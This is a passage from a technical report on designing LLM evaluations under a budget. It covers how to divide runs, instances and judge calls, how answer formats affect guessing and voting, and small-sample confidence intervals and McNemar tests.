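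R_B* = √(σ_B² (c_p + c_A) / ((ω² + σ_A²) c_B)).

When instances are free and plentiful, the evaluator should run the expensive method once on as many instances as possible and consider running the cheap baseline more than once on each.

Suppose method A is a vote over 40 calls, the baseline B is a single call, and each call costs one cent. The budget is $400. The between-instance variance of the difference is 0.05, and each method has a within-instance variance of 0.10. With free instances, the formula gives √(0.10 × 0.40 / (0.15 × 0.01)), or 5.2 baseline runs. This table compares several designs that use the same budget, with 5% significance and 80% power:

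| Runs of the 40-call method | Runs of the baseline | Instances | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 975 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 952 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 888 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 800 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 40 | 500 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 493 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 470 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 195 | 6.0 |

Running the baseline five times reduces the number of instances by 9% but lowers V from 0.25 to 0.17. With one run of each method, the evaluator would need about 1,306 instances and $535 to detect the same 3.9-point difference. Running both methods five times is the worst choice in the table. The comparison is still fair when the methods have different numbers of runs, because averaging a method's scores doesn't change its expected accuracy.

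The equal variances are a simplification, since a vote probably varies less between runs than a single call does. If the vote's within-instance variance were 0.05, the best number of baseline runs would rise from about five to about six.

The answer changes if instances cost money. Under the whole-number rule, a second run of the 40-call method is worthwhile once an instance costs more than 40 cents, and a third once it costs more than $1.20. At $1 per instance, the formulas suggest about two runs of the method and 14 of the baseline. The $400 then covers 206 instances, and the smallest detectable difference is 6.4 points. With one run of each, the budget would cover 283 instances, but the smallest detectable difference would be 8.3 points.

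### When the instances run out

Most evaluators use an existing benchmark, where instances are free but limited in number. Suppose only 198 are available. Running each method once on all of them costs $81 and is enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The remaining $319 of the budget can only be spent on repeated runs.

The full budget allows $2.02 per instance. The ratio rule gives 4.4 runs of the 40-call method and 27.6 of the baseline. Four runs of the method cost $1.60, which leaves enough for 42 runs of the baseline. V is then 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0024 = 0.0774, and the design can detect a difference of 5.5 points. Stopping at 27 baseline runs would save about $30 in total and raise the detectable difference by less than a tenth of a point.

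More runs cannot bring V below 0.05, so even with unlimited runs on these 198 instances, the smallest detectable difference would be 4.5 points. One run on each of 975 instances achieves the same for $400. Zhou and colleagues use the term *variance ceiling* for the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance. It is 1 + σ_w²/σ_b² for one method's accuracy and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for this comparison, so repetition can shrink the detectable difference here by a factor of at most √5.

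Miller gives a similar illustration, also with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the variances from the previous section (1/6 within instances for each model and an ω² of 1/9), going from one sample per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Conventional rounding gives 13.3 and 7.6, and correcting ω² to 1/12 gives 12.9 and 6.8.) With Miller's ω², unlimited samples would reduce it only to 6.6. Using ten times as many questions with one sample each would reduce it to 4.2, with the same number of calls as taking ten samples on each of the 198 questions.

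If the evaluator cares only about these particular instances, ω² drops out of V and there is no floor. The 198-instance design with four and 42 runs would detect a difference of 3.3 points in benchmark accuracy, compared with 8.9 points with one run each.

An evaluator can also spend spare money on different wordings of the same questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of calls on MMLU among questions, prompt variants and identical repeats. Adding only questions stopped reducing the error when the questions ran out, at which point the paper's recommended strategy uses new prompts. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, similarly advise against repeating every wording just to average out random outcomes. Their advice makes sense for claims that should hold across wordings, because identical repeats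 can't show whether the result depends on the wording the evaluator chose.

### Estimating the variances

All these formulas need separate values for the two kinds of variance. With one run of each method, an evaluator can calculate V from the paired differences but can't tell how much of it more runs would remove. Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding this out is the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per instance.

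The five-instance table at the start of the report has four runs per instance and mean scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. To estimate the within-instance variance, the evaluator multiplies each mean by one minus itself, averages over the instances, and scales the result by R/(R − 1), which is 4/3 here. This gives 0.167. The sample variance of the five means is 0.156, but it includes run noise of 0.167/4. Subtracting that noise leaves an estimated between-instance variance of 0.115. To estimate ω² when comparing two methods, the evaluator takes the sample variance of the per-instance differences between their means and subtracts σ_A²/R_A and σ_B²/R_B.

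Five instances are far too few in practice, and a small pilot can give a negative estimate of ω². Moderate errors in the estimates do little harm, though, because the best number of runs depends on the square root of the variance ratio and the cost curve is flat near its minimum.

The evaluator can also repeat only some of the instances. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* with stored results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They estimated a model's average over five recorded runs on each of 880 tasks, using 1,100 of the 4,400 outcomes. They took one run from every task and a second from 220 tasks chosen at random. If the pairs of runs seldom disagree, the unseen runs probably wouldn't change the score much, which justifies a narrower confidence interval. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from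 1,100 outcomes drawn at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that without repeats, an interval with guaranteed coverage must stay wide even if every task always gives the same result, because the data can't rule out variation between runs. Their method did poorly on agents. In tests where a run could include up to two agent episodes, the method's intervals were narrower than the random design's in only six of 144 conditions. The intervals describe performance on a fixed benchmark, so they don't cover uncertainty about new tasks.

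### More runs on noisier instances

Giving every instance the same number of runs wastes money on instances that a method always passes or always fails. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a survey sample among groups whose members vary by different amounts. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) states the rule, now known as Neyman allocation, that a group's share of the sample should be proportional to its size times its standard deviation. In an evaluation, each instance is a group of possible runs, and all groups have equal weight.

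If instance i has within-instance variance σ_i² and gets R_i runs, the run noise in the average accuracy has variance (1/N²) × Σ σ_i²/R_i. One more run on that instance reduces its term in the sum by σ_i²/(R_i(R_i + 1)). The total is smallest when this gain is about the same everywhere, which happens when

R_i = total runs × σ_i / Σ σ_j.

For right-or-wrong scores, σ_i is 0.5 when the method succeeds half the time, 0.3 when it succeeds 90% of the time and about 0.1 at 99%. An instance with a 50% success rate should therefore get five times as many runs as one with a 99% success rate. When runs differ in price, the number of runs per instance should be proportional to σ_i divided by the square root of the price, as in the comparison of two methods.

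If the observed means in the five-instance example are the true success rates, the results for instances A and E never vary, so one run each is enough. The other 18 runs go to B, C and D, six each. This reduces the standard error from run noise to 6.5 points, compared with 7.9 points when every instance gets four runs. The evaluator must average the runs within each instance before averaging across instances. Pooling all the runs would give the uncertain instances extra weight and usually pull the accuracy towards one half.

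Rounding the formula's answers to whole numbers doesn't always give the best allocation. An exact method is to start with one run per instance and keep giving the next run to the instance with the largest σ_i²/(R_i(R_i + 1)). *Optimal multi-wave sampling* points out that the exact solution is equivalent to the method for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states.

In practice the σ_i are unknown. Jo and Wilson describe a two-step version in which the evaluator queries the model a few times on each question to estimate the standard deviations, then divides the remaining budget in proportion to them. (Their standard deviations measure variation across rewordings of a question.) This procedure can misallocate the budget when scores are right-or-wrong. If a method solves an instance 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three pilot runs will all succeed. The estimated standard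 deviation is then zero, so the instance gets no further runs.

The same problem arises in other experiments. *When and How to Pilot* (2026), which studies two-wave experiments, attributes the loss to trusting a variance estimate that is too small. Cai and Rafi (2022) show in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split, particularly when the true variances are similar. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that the two-step method beats equal allocation when variances differ and the sample is large enough.

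A simple remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each pilot count. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this when dividing human checks among groups of model outputs, with a pilot of ten outputs per group. For an instance with three successes in three runs, this gives an estimated success rate of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.33. For one with two successes in three, the standard deviation is 0.48. The first instance would therefore get about two-thirds as many further runs as the second.

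Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, tested how much of the theoretical gain is achievable. They generated 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 problems with six models, yielding 107 usable combinations of model and benchmark. If the success rates had been known in advance, Neyman allocation would have reduced the variance from run noise by about 60% relative to equal allocation. With success rates estimated from pilot runs, it reduced the variance by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even with the best pilot size chosen in hindsight. The researchers' own method uses the results on all problems to improve the estimate for each one, so a problem whose pilot runs all succeed still has a small positive estimated variance. This method reduced the variance by 12.8% at an average of eight runs per problem and by 33.6% at 64.

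Reusing the pilot runs can also bias the scores. Suppose a method's true success rate on an instance is 90%, and the evaluator runs it twice, adding eight more runs only if the results disagree. Both runs succeed with probability 0.81, for a score of 1, and two failures score 0. The runs disagree with probability 0.18, in which case the expected score over all ten runs is 0.82. The overall expected score is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.82, or about 96% instead of 90%. On an instance with a 10% success rate, it would be about 4%, so the procedure makes a method look better on easy instances and worse on hard ones.

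Shen and colleagues avoid this by giving every task at least one new run after the pilot. They average the pilot and the later runs separately, then combine the two averages with a weight they chose before seeing any results.

Neyman allocation has limited value for expensive multi-call methods. In the 198-instance design, run noise accounts for only 0.027 of the total V of 0.077. Reducing run noise by 12.8% would lower the detectable difference from 5.5 to 5.4 points, and even perfect knowledge of the success rates would lower it only to about 4.9. The evaluator also has to wait for the pilot results before assigning the remaining runs. Shen and colleagues found a clear saving in total running time only at 16 or more runs per task, which few people could afford for a 40-call method. The technique is most useful for cheap methods on a fixed benchmark, where run noise is the only uncertainty.

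### When scoring needs judge calls

Some tasks have no answer key or automated test, so evaluators ask another language model, the judge, to score each response. The judge may give the same response different scores on different calls, which adds another source of noise. Some responses are much harder to score consistently than others, so adaptive allocation can help here too.

In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) first make an equal number of judge calls for every response. They then give each further call to the response with the largest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far, using a deliberately high estimate of the variance. They tested the method on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, by drawing from 30 stored judge ratings per response. For helpfulness scores from one judge, GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error on any response averaged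 0.265 after 50,000 adaptive calls and 0.291 after 100,000 equally divided calls. They report that the adaptive method needs about half as many calls for the same error. But 50,000 adaptive calls gave a smaller error than 100,000 equally divided calls in only four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute, and the results depended on tuning the length of the initial phase.

Their goal was to minimize the worst error on any single response, which requires dividing calls in proportion to each response's variance. Benchmark accuracy is an average, so calls should instead be divided in proportion to the standard deviation. If every response has some judge noise, dividing calls in proportion to the variance gives an average score with exactly the same variance as dividing them equally.

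*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers both goals and allows for several judges with different prices. The best judge for each response has the lowest product of price and variance. To minimise the total squared error, the number of calls to that judge should be proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the price. The method first estimates the variances, adds a margin so that no response appears noise-free, and then calculates the final scores only from new calls.

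The earlier formula also gives the best number of judge calls per run, with runs in place of instances and judge calls in place of runs. In the $400 example with free instances, suppose a one-cent judge call adds a variance of 0.05 to each score of the 40-call method. About four judge calls per run would then be best, because each costs so little compared with the run it scores.

Lee and colleagues assume that every judge is right on average. More calls can't correct a judge that isn't, or remove the effect of how the evaluator words the judge's instructions. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowered a Qwen judge's temperature from 1 to 0 and found that repeated calls agreed more often, but the estimated effect of the wording rose nearly fivefold. Some of the budget for judge calls should therefore go to testing different wordings of the instructions.

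## Answer formats: how they change the noise and where instances should go

A dataset's *answer format* is the form its answers must take: one of two options, one of several options, a number, free text or code. The format affects the size of the observed gain, the variance of the paired differences and often the price of an instance. Detecting the same improvement in a method can therefore take two or three times as many instances in one format as in another.

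### Guessing

Suppose a method raises the share of questions that a model truly solves from 60% to 70%, and the model guesses at random on the rest. If t is the share truly solved and each question has k options, the observed accuracy is t + (1 − t)/k. A gain in t then appears as a gain only (1 − 1/k) times as large. This table uses Wang's rule that V is about p(1−p), with p midway between the two accuracies, and the usual 5% significance and 80% power:

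| Format | Accuracy before and after | Observed gain (points) | V | Instances needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 60%, 70% | 10 | 0.2275 | 179 |
| Ten options | 64%, 73% | 9 | 0.216 | 209 |
| Four options | 70%, 77.5% | 7.5 | 0.194 | 270 |
| Two options | 80%, 85% | 5 | 0.144 | 453 |

The two-option format needs the most instances even though its scores have the lowest variance. Halving the gain quadruples N, and the lower variance only partly offsets this increase.

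The rule for V is rough here, because guessing adds disagreements between the methods. In the open format, a variance of 0.2275 and a ten-point gain mean that only the better method solves about 17% of questions, only the other solves about 7%, and neither solves 23%. If the two methods guess independently on that 23%, the comparison needs 362 four-option or 728 two-option questions. If they always make the same guess there, it needs 241 four-option or 365 two-option questions. Two methods built on one model probably need a number between these, since a model tends to pick the same wrong option each time.

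Models also do better than random guessing by ruling options out. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured this by pooling the options of several related questions into one list and asking models to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should score just as well with the pooled list. On QuALITY, a reading test, pooling five four-option questions at a time lowered accuracy by 3 points for the strongest model and by 24 for two of the weaker ones. The longer prompt didn't cause the drop, because accuracy didn't fall when the list was filled with obviously unrelated options.

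The gap between the best and worst models was 25 points with ordinary multiple choice and 46 with pooling. Random guessing in ordinary multiple choice explains only part of this difference, since it would have reduced a 46-point gap to about 36. The gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 3.9 points with ordinary multiple choice and 8.6 with pooling. By Wang's rule, detecting the 3.9-point gap takes about 480 questions and detecting the 8.6-point gap takes about 150. The estimate of 150 is too low, because a model can use each pooled option only once, which makes the scores within a group correlated.

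Other comparisons also find that options help models a great deal. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models scored 12 to 39 points lower on the same problems when they had to write code to compute the answer than when they chose from options. The range depends partly on whether problems with faulty answer keys are included. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined outputs with an error in the reasoning, the final answer or both. On one set of true/false questions, about 96% of these outputs from Gemma had wrong reasoning but the right answer.

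Some benchmarks correct for guessing by reporting (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which averages 0 for a random guesser and is 1 for a perfect score. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of audiovisual arts understanding, does this because its questions have different numbers of options. *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, multiplies the chances of guessing each part of an answer correctly. If an answer had two yes/no fields and a choice among five values, a random guesser would have a 1/20 chance of getting it all right, so asking for several fields is an easy way to make guessing harder.

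In the table above, the correction would restore every observed gain to ten points. It would also scale up the noise by the same factor, so the evaluator would still need just as many instances. The correction matters when comparing gains across formats, because in raw accuracy the method appears to help twice as much on open questions as on two-option ones, although the improvement is identical.

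### Graded scores

A score may also be the share of tests a program passes or the share of a rubric an essay satisfies. For any score s between 0 and 1, s² is no larger than s. The average of s² is therefore at most the mean score p, and the variance is at most p − p², or p(1−p). The variance reaches that limit only when every score is 0 or 1. Miller notes that Meta's Llama 3 report used the formula for right-or-wrong scores on fractional scores such as F1, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

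Suppose each task has four equally weighted criteria and a method meets each of them 65% of the time. If the correlation between success on any two criteria is 0.5, the variance of the task score is 62.5% of the variance of a single criterion, which is 0.2275. If the paired variance shrinks in the same proportion, detecting a ten-point gain takes 112 instances instead of 179.

But partial credit can also shrink the measured gain. If a method moves 10% of tasks from meeting three of four criteria to meeting all four, the share of tasks fully completed rises by ten points, while the average graded score rises by only 2.5. To be as sensitive as pass/fail, the graded score would need a paired variance one-sixteenth as large. Graded scoring is most useful when a method improves answers of every quality, and it can be worse than pass/fail when the method mainly finishes work that was nearly complete.

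*L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on second-language education, scores a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it passes and dividing by the total of the positive weights. Penalties can push a score below zero, and the benchmark then reports 0. Without that floor, the p(1−p) limit wouldn't apply. With three runs on each of 1,000 tasks, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance in a model's score, so further runs could remove at most 15% of it. Run noise would probably make up a larger share of the variance in a paired comparison.

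Finer grades can be harder to assign. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, compared the verdicts of model judges with those of people. Agreement, measured by an F1 score averaged over the grades, was 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or not met, and 0.53 to 0.57 when the judges could also award partial credit. Some of that drop is expected, because three grades allow more ways to disagree than two. Judging each criterion as pass or fail and averaging the verdicts, as *L2-Bench* does, avoids most of the problem and still gives a graded score for the task.

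### Unreadable answers

An evaluation program has to find the final answer in the model's text and usually scores an unreadable answer as wrong. Closed formats such as multiple choice tend to cause fewer of these failures. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, a judge model extracted an answer from 99.98% of multiple-choice responses and 97.87% of open-ended ones, where models sometimes named several candidates without choosing. Numbers can be as easy to read as option letters. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.1% of answers on GSM8K were unreadable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, most failures came from responses without the required box around the final answer.

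Differences between models are often larger than differences between formats. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark that combines text and images, extracted a valid option from more than 93% of responses for nine of ten open models, but from only 77% for the tenth, Llama-4-Maverick. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) measured how often a small group of answers included at least one invalid answer. For a Qwen model, the rate never exceeded 0.2%. For a Llama model, it was 14.0% with codes as answers and 8.2% with labels on one dataset, but slightly lower with codes on another.

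If 5% of each method's answers are unreadable, regardless of whether they are correct, the earlier example needs 205 open questions instead of 179. At 14%, it needs 262. Unequal rates are a bigger problem because they create a difference between the methods that more instances can't remove. If two methods both solve 65% of questions, but 2% of one's answers and 8% of the other's are unreadable, the first will appear 3.9 points better.

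Voting can create such an imbalance, because a single unreadable call scores zero, while a vote can ignore unreadable answers and count the rest. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports an extreme case in stored outputs from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, on Snarks, a two-option task about sarcasm. Single responses were right 28.2% of the time, well below chance, because so many were invalid. A vote over nine responses scored 68.3% when it ignored invalid answers and 19.2% when it treated them as one shared wrong answer. Depending on that choice, voting could therefore appear to raise accuracy by 40 points or lower it by nine. On GPQA and the similar SuperGPQA, where few of the stored answers were invalid, the choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

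The rule for extracting answers can matter as much. With a strict rule that accepted only the last boxed expression, 36.5% of a base model's outputs on MATH problems were unusable, and its nine-vote accuracy fell from 54.9% to 37.4%. A further-trained version of the same model lost only 0.1 points. An evaluator should settle on the extraction rule before seeing the scores, report the failure rate for each method, and let the single-call baseline retry unreadable answers. Otherwise, some of the apparent benefit of voting may come only from better formatting.

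### When wrong answers agree

The number of possible wrong answers also affects how well voting works. In an example from Gui and colleagues, an evaluator draws nine responses at random from 20 stored responses to one question, eight of which are correct. On average, 3.6 of the nine will be correct. If all 12 wrong responses give the same answer, the correct answer needs at least five votes to win, and the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, two correct votes are enough, and one correct vote has a one-in-nine chance of winning the tie-break. The vote is then right 97.8% of the time.

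In both cases a single response is right 40% of the time, so a single-call evaluation would not distinguish them. The answer format limits how far the wrong votes can spread. Gui and colleagues prove that an even spread is the best case for the correct answer, which gives these ranges for the same pool:

| Format | Possible wrong answers | Voting accuracy if wrong answers all agree | Voting accuracy if they spread evenly |
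|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 1 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Four options | 3 | 20.5% | 70.3% |
| Ten options | 9 | 20.5% | 92.2% |
| Open answer | 12 or more | 20.5% | 97.8% |

With two options, every valid wrong vote goes to the same answer, which is why the 40-call vote described earlier helped at a 60% success rate and hurt at 40%. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a vote over unlimited calls would gain nothing on average, but it would change the expected score on individual questions by up to 50 points in either direction. The between-instance variance of the difference would be 1/12. So unless the model is right more than half the time on most questions, a two-option dataset can add a lot of noise to the comparison while showing no overall gain from voting.

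A similar problem appears with four options. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively, by up to 47 points. By Wang's rule, detecting these average gains would take about 2,500 questions for the first model and 1,000 for the second. Stronger models that favour the right answer on most questions should benefit from voting on more of them.

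Open answers make it more likely, but not certain, that the correct answer can win with a minority of the votes. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined votes among 50 GPT-4.1 answers in which a wrong answer won, using GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition without answer options. Simulations that scattered the wrong votes at random reproduced only 34% to 55% of the observed agreement. Allowing for each question's popular wrong answers reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The best case in the table is therefore too optimistic for planning, even when answers are open.

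Ties are also more common with open answers, occurring in 7.5% of the AIME votes and 0.8% of the GPQA votes, so the tie-breaking rule matters more. Open formats can also split the correct vote between equivalent answers. On one problem in Gui and colleagues' data, four responses gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5. Merging all the correct forms raised the base model's accuracy by only 0.8 points overall, but deciding which answers count as the same is much harder for free text and code.

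An evaluator planning to test voting therefore needs a pilot in each format, which should record each answer as well as whether it was correct. Using correctness alone, Gui and colleagues could only narrow nine-vote accuracy on SuperGPQA to a range 16 to 33 points wide, depending on the model. Adding the number of invalid answers and the number of options narrowed the range to 8 to 14 points, and full answer counts allow an exact calculation.

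### Instances for a precise average

Many evaluations end with an average over several datasets. Let dataset k have weight w_k in that average, N_k instances, paired variance V_k, and a cost c_k for running both methods on one instance. The variance of the average gain is

Σ w_k² V_k/N_k.

One more instance from dataset k reduces this by about w_k² V_k/N_k² and costs c_k. As with extra runs, the best allocation gives the same reduction per dollar everywhere, which happens when

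N_k is proportional to w_k √(V_k/c_k).

To spend a budget B exactly, the evaluator multiplies each of these values by B and divides by Σ w_j √(V_j c_j). This is Neyman allocation with unequal costs. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a survey software manual, gives the same formula with population groups in place of datasets.

The two-option, four-option and open datasets from the guessing example have variances of 0.144, 0.194 and 0.2275. Suppose an open question uses three units of budget because the answers are longer, the others use one unit each, and the total budget is 3,000 units. With equal weights, the formula gives 692, 803 and 502 instances. Taking 600 from each dataset would use the same budget, and the optimal allocation reduces the variance by only about 4% compared with that equal split. The minimum detectable difference for the average falls from 2.87 to 2.81 points.

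The gain is small because the formula takes square roots, so moderate differences in variance and cost have little effect. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found a similarly modest benefit from grouping test questions by how uncertain another model's answers were. The mean squared error was 90.9% of that from plain random sampling when each group supplied the same number of questions, and 83.7% when the numbers were based on estimated variability.

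A large difference in price changes the allocation substantially. If the third dataset tests an agent and costs 50 units per instance, a budget of 52,000 buys 1,000 instances from each dataset. The formula instead gives 4,706, 5,463 and 837, which reduces the variance by 40%. Few benchmarks have as many questions as the two larger allocations require. If a dataset has fewer instances than the formula assigns it, the evaluator should use all of them and apply the formula again to the remaining money and datasets.

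The evaluator needs to calculate the gain on each dataset separately and then apply the chosen weights, because pooling all the instances would give the cheap datasets more influence. In the agent example, gains of 5, 7.5 and 10 points would produce a pooled gain of 6.6 points instead of the intended average of 7.5.

Correcting the scores for guessing also changes the allocation, because it multiplies the variance of the two-option scores by four and that of the four-option scores by 16/9. In the 3,000-unit example, the best instance counts become 1,048, 811 and 380, and the two-option dataset moves from second-largest to largest. It therefore makes sense to choose the scale of the final average before dividing the budget.

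The variances also depend on which two methods are being compared. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, from an online text on survey sampling, warns that the best allocation for one variable may be far from the best for another. An allocation tuned to compare voting with a single call might work poorly for comparing debate with an agent. If several comparisons matter and prices are similar, equal numbers are a reasonable compromise, and debate studies often use them.

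A small existing dataset can make an equally weighted average very imprecise. Wang expects that averaging results on about 10,000 MMLU questions and about 100 HumanEval problems would probably work worse than using MMLU alone, and suggests combining z-scores (each gain divided by its standard error) instead. The combined z-score can show whether one method is better overall, but it doesn't measure the size of the gain, because z-scores grow with the number of instances.

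### Instances for separate claims

A precise average doesn't guarantee a reliable result on each dataset. To detect the gain on each one separately, the evaluator applies the sample-size formula to each in turn, which gives 453 two-option, 270 four-option and 179 open questions. The total cost is 1,260 units. This table compares the power of three ways to spend that amount:

| Allocation | Two options | Four options | Open answer |
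|---|---|---|---|
| Sized for separate gains | 453 instances, 80% power | 270 instances, 80% power | 179 instances, 80% power |
| Most precise average | 290 instances, 61% power | 337 instances, 88% power | 211 instances, 86% power |
| Equal numbers | 252 instances, 55% power | 252 instances, 77% power | 252 instances, 91% power |

Using the same number of instances in each dataset was nearly optimal for estimating the average, but it gives the two-option dataset little better than a 50% chance of detecting its expected gain. The rule for the average ignores the size of the expected gain, while the separate calculation for each dataset divides by the square of that gain.

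Showing only that the method improves the average across the three datasets takes about 420 units, a third of what three separate results would take. The expected average gain of 7.5 points can be detected with 80% power using 97, 112 and 70 instances from the respective datasets. But a positive average could come from one dataset while the method has no effect, or does harm, on the others.

Separate claims also call for the multiple-testing corrections described earlier. A Bonferroni correction for three tests raises each N by about a third. An evaluator who wants to claim an improvement on every dataset needs no such correction, because all three tests have to succeed. However, if the tests are independent and each has 80% power, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 50% more instances from each dataset.

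Showing that a method works better in one format than another takes the most instances. Suppose the gains on two-option and open questions, after correction for guessing, differ by five points. Detecting that difference takes about 4,800 instances, roughly 2,950 with two options and 1,850 with open answers, even when an instance costs the same to run in either format. With only a few hundred instances from each dataset, the evaluator can't conclude that the format made a difference just because the gain was significant in one format and not the other.

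## Simulations and resampling: where the formulas fail

The sample-size formulas assume that an average score follows a bell curve and that the instances are unrelated. Researchers can test both assumptions by simulation. They choose a true accuracy, generate thousands of artificial evaluations from it, and calculate the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value, called the *coverage*. If coverage is well below 95%, the error bars are too short and evaluators will declare too many differences.

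### Error bars in small evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual interval, the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using a bell curve in large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, then generated 200 evaluations from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 instances. Even with 100 instances, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often in smaller evaluations.

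The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies. For 100 instances, the binomial distribution gives coverage of 94.3% when the true accuracy is 50%, but only 87.7% when it is 95%. The usual interval is therefore least reliable for methods that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Its standard error depends on the observed accuracy, so a lucky streak raises the score and shortens the error bar. A method that gets 20 out of 20 right has an interval from 100% to 100%, and one that gets 19 right has an interval from 85% to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

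They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval keeps every candidate accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate accuracy. For 20 out of 20, this gives 84% to 100%. At a true accuracy of 95% with 100 instances, its coverage is 96.6%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, then updates on the results. It gives almost the same answer here. The simulation gave the Bayesian method an advantage by drawing the true accuracies from the uniform distribution it assumes. When the researchers changed that distribution, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual interval.

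When Bowyer and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, every non-Bayesian method they tried had coverage well below the nominal level in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the paper behind the evalstats software package, covers more alternatives at 15 to 100 instances. For right-or-wrong scores, it recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each discordant count (the instances only A got right and those only B got right) before calculating the difference. Suppose that, out of 50 instances, there are four that only A got right and none that only B got right. The usual paired interval runs from 0.5 to 15.5 points and excludes zero, while the Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.3 to 16.7 and includes it. In the simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method,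 which deteriorated beyond about 125 instances.

Resampling the instances doesn't solve the problem with small samples. In the evalstats simulations, no bootstrap interval reached 95% coverage for paired right-or-wrong scores, even at 100 instances. But Kotawala found that at 500 instances, the bootstrap's false-positive rate stayed within one percentage point of the intended 5%.

A very small test set can show little about which prompts are better. One evalstats example uses real data from eight prompts run on 120 support tickets, with 20 tickets repeatedly drawn at random. The prompt with the highest score on the 20 was not the best one in 43% of draws. Ordinary bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true value 88% of the time, and intervals from a more elaborate bootstrap did so only 82% of the time. With Bonett–Price intervals and a correction for all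 28 comparisons, 20 tickets ruled out the worst prompt in just 3% of draws, compared with 97% for 80 tickets.

### When only a few instances separate the methods

McNemar's test has a similar weakness. If two methods are equally good, each discordant instance is as likely to favour one as the other. In the example with a 4 to 0 split, the large-sample formula gives 4/√4 = 2, for a p-value of 0.046. The exact test instead uses the probability that four fair coin tosses all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. A 5 to 0 split gives 0.0625, so with five or fewer discordant instances, no split is significant at the 0.05 level under the exact test.

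The exact test errs on the side of caution, because only a few p-values are possible and the largest one below 0.05 may be far below it. A compromise, the mid-p test, counts only half the probability of the observed split. This table lists the least lopsided split that is significant at the 5% level:

| Discordant instances | Large-sample test | Exact test | Mid-p test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4–0 | none | none |
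| 5 | 5–0 | none | 5–0 |
| 8 | 7–1 | 8–0 | 7–1 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 9–1 | 9–1 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 15–5 | 15–5 |
| 50 | 32–18 | 33–17 | 32–18 |

The mid-p test can slightly exceed its stated error rate. With exactly five discordant instances, it counts a 5–0 or 0–5 split as significant at the 5% level, but equally good methods would produce such a split 6.25% of the time. The evalstats paper still recommends the test for small samples because its overall error rate stayed close to 5%. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanning, instead follows a common convention of using the exact test below 25 discordant instances and a corrected large-sample test otherwise.

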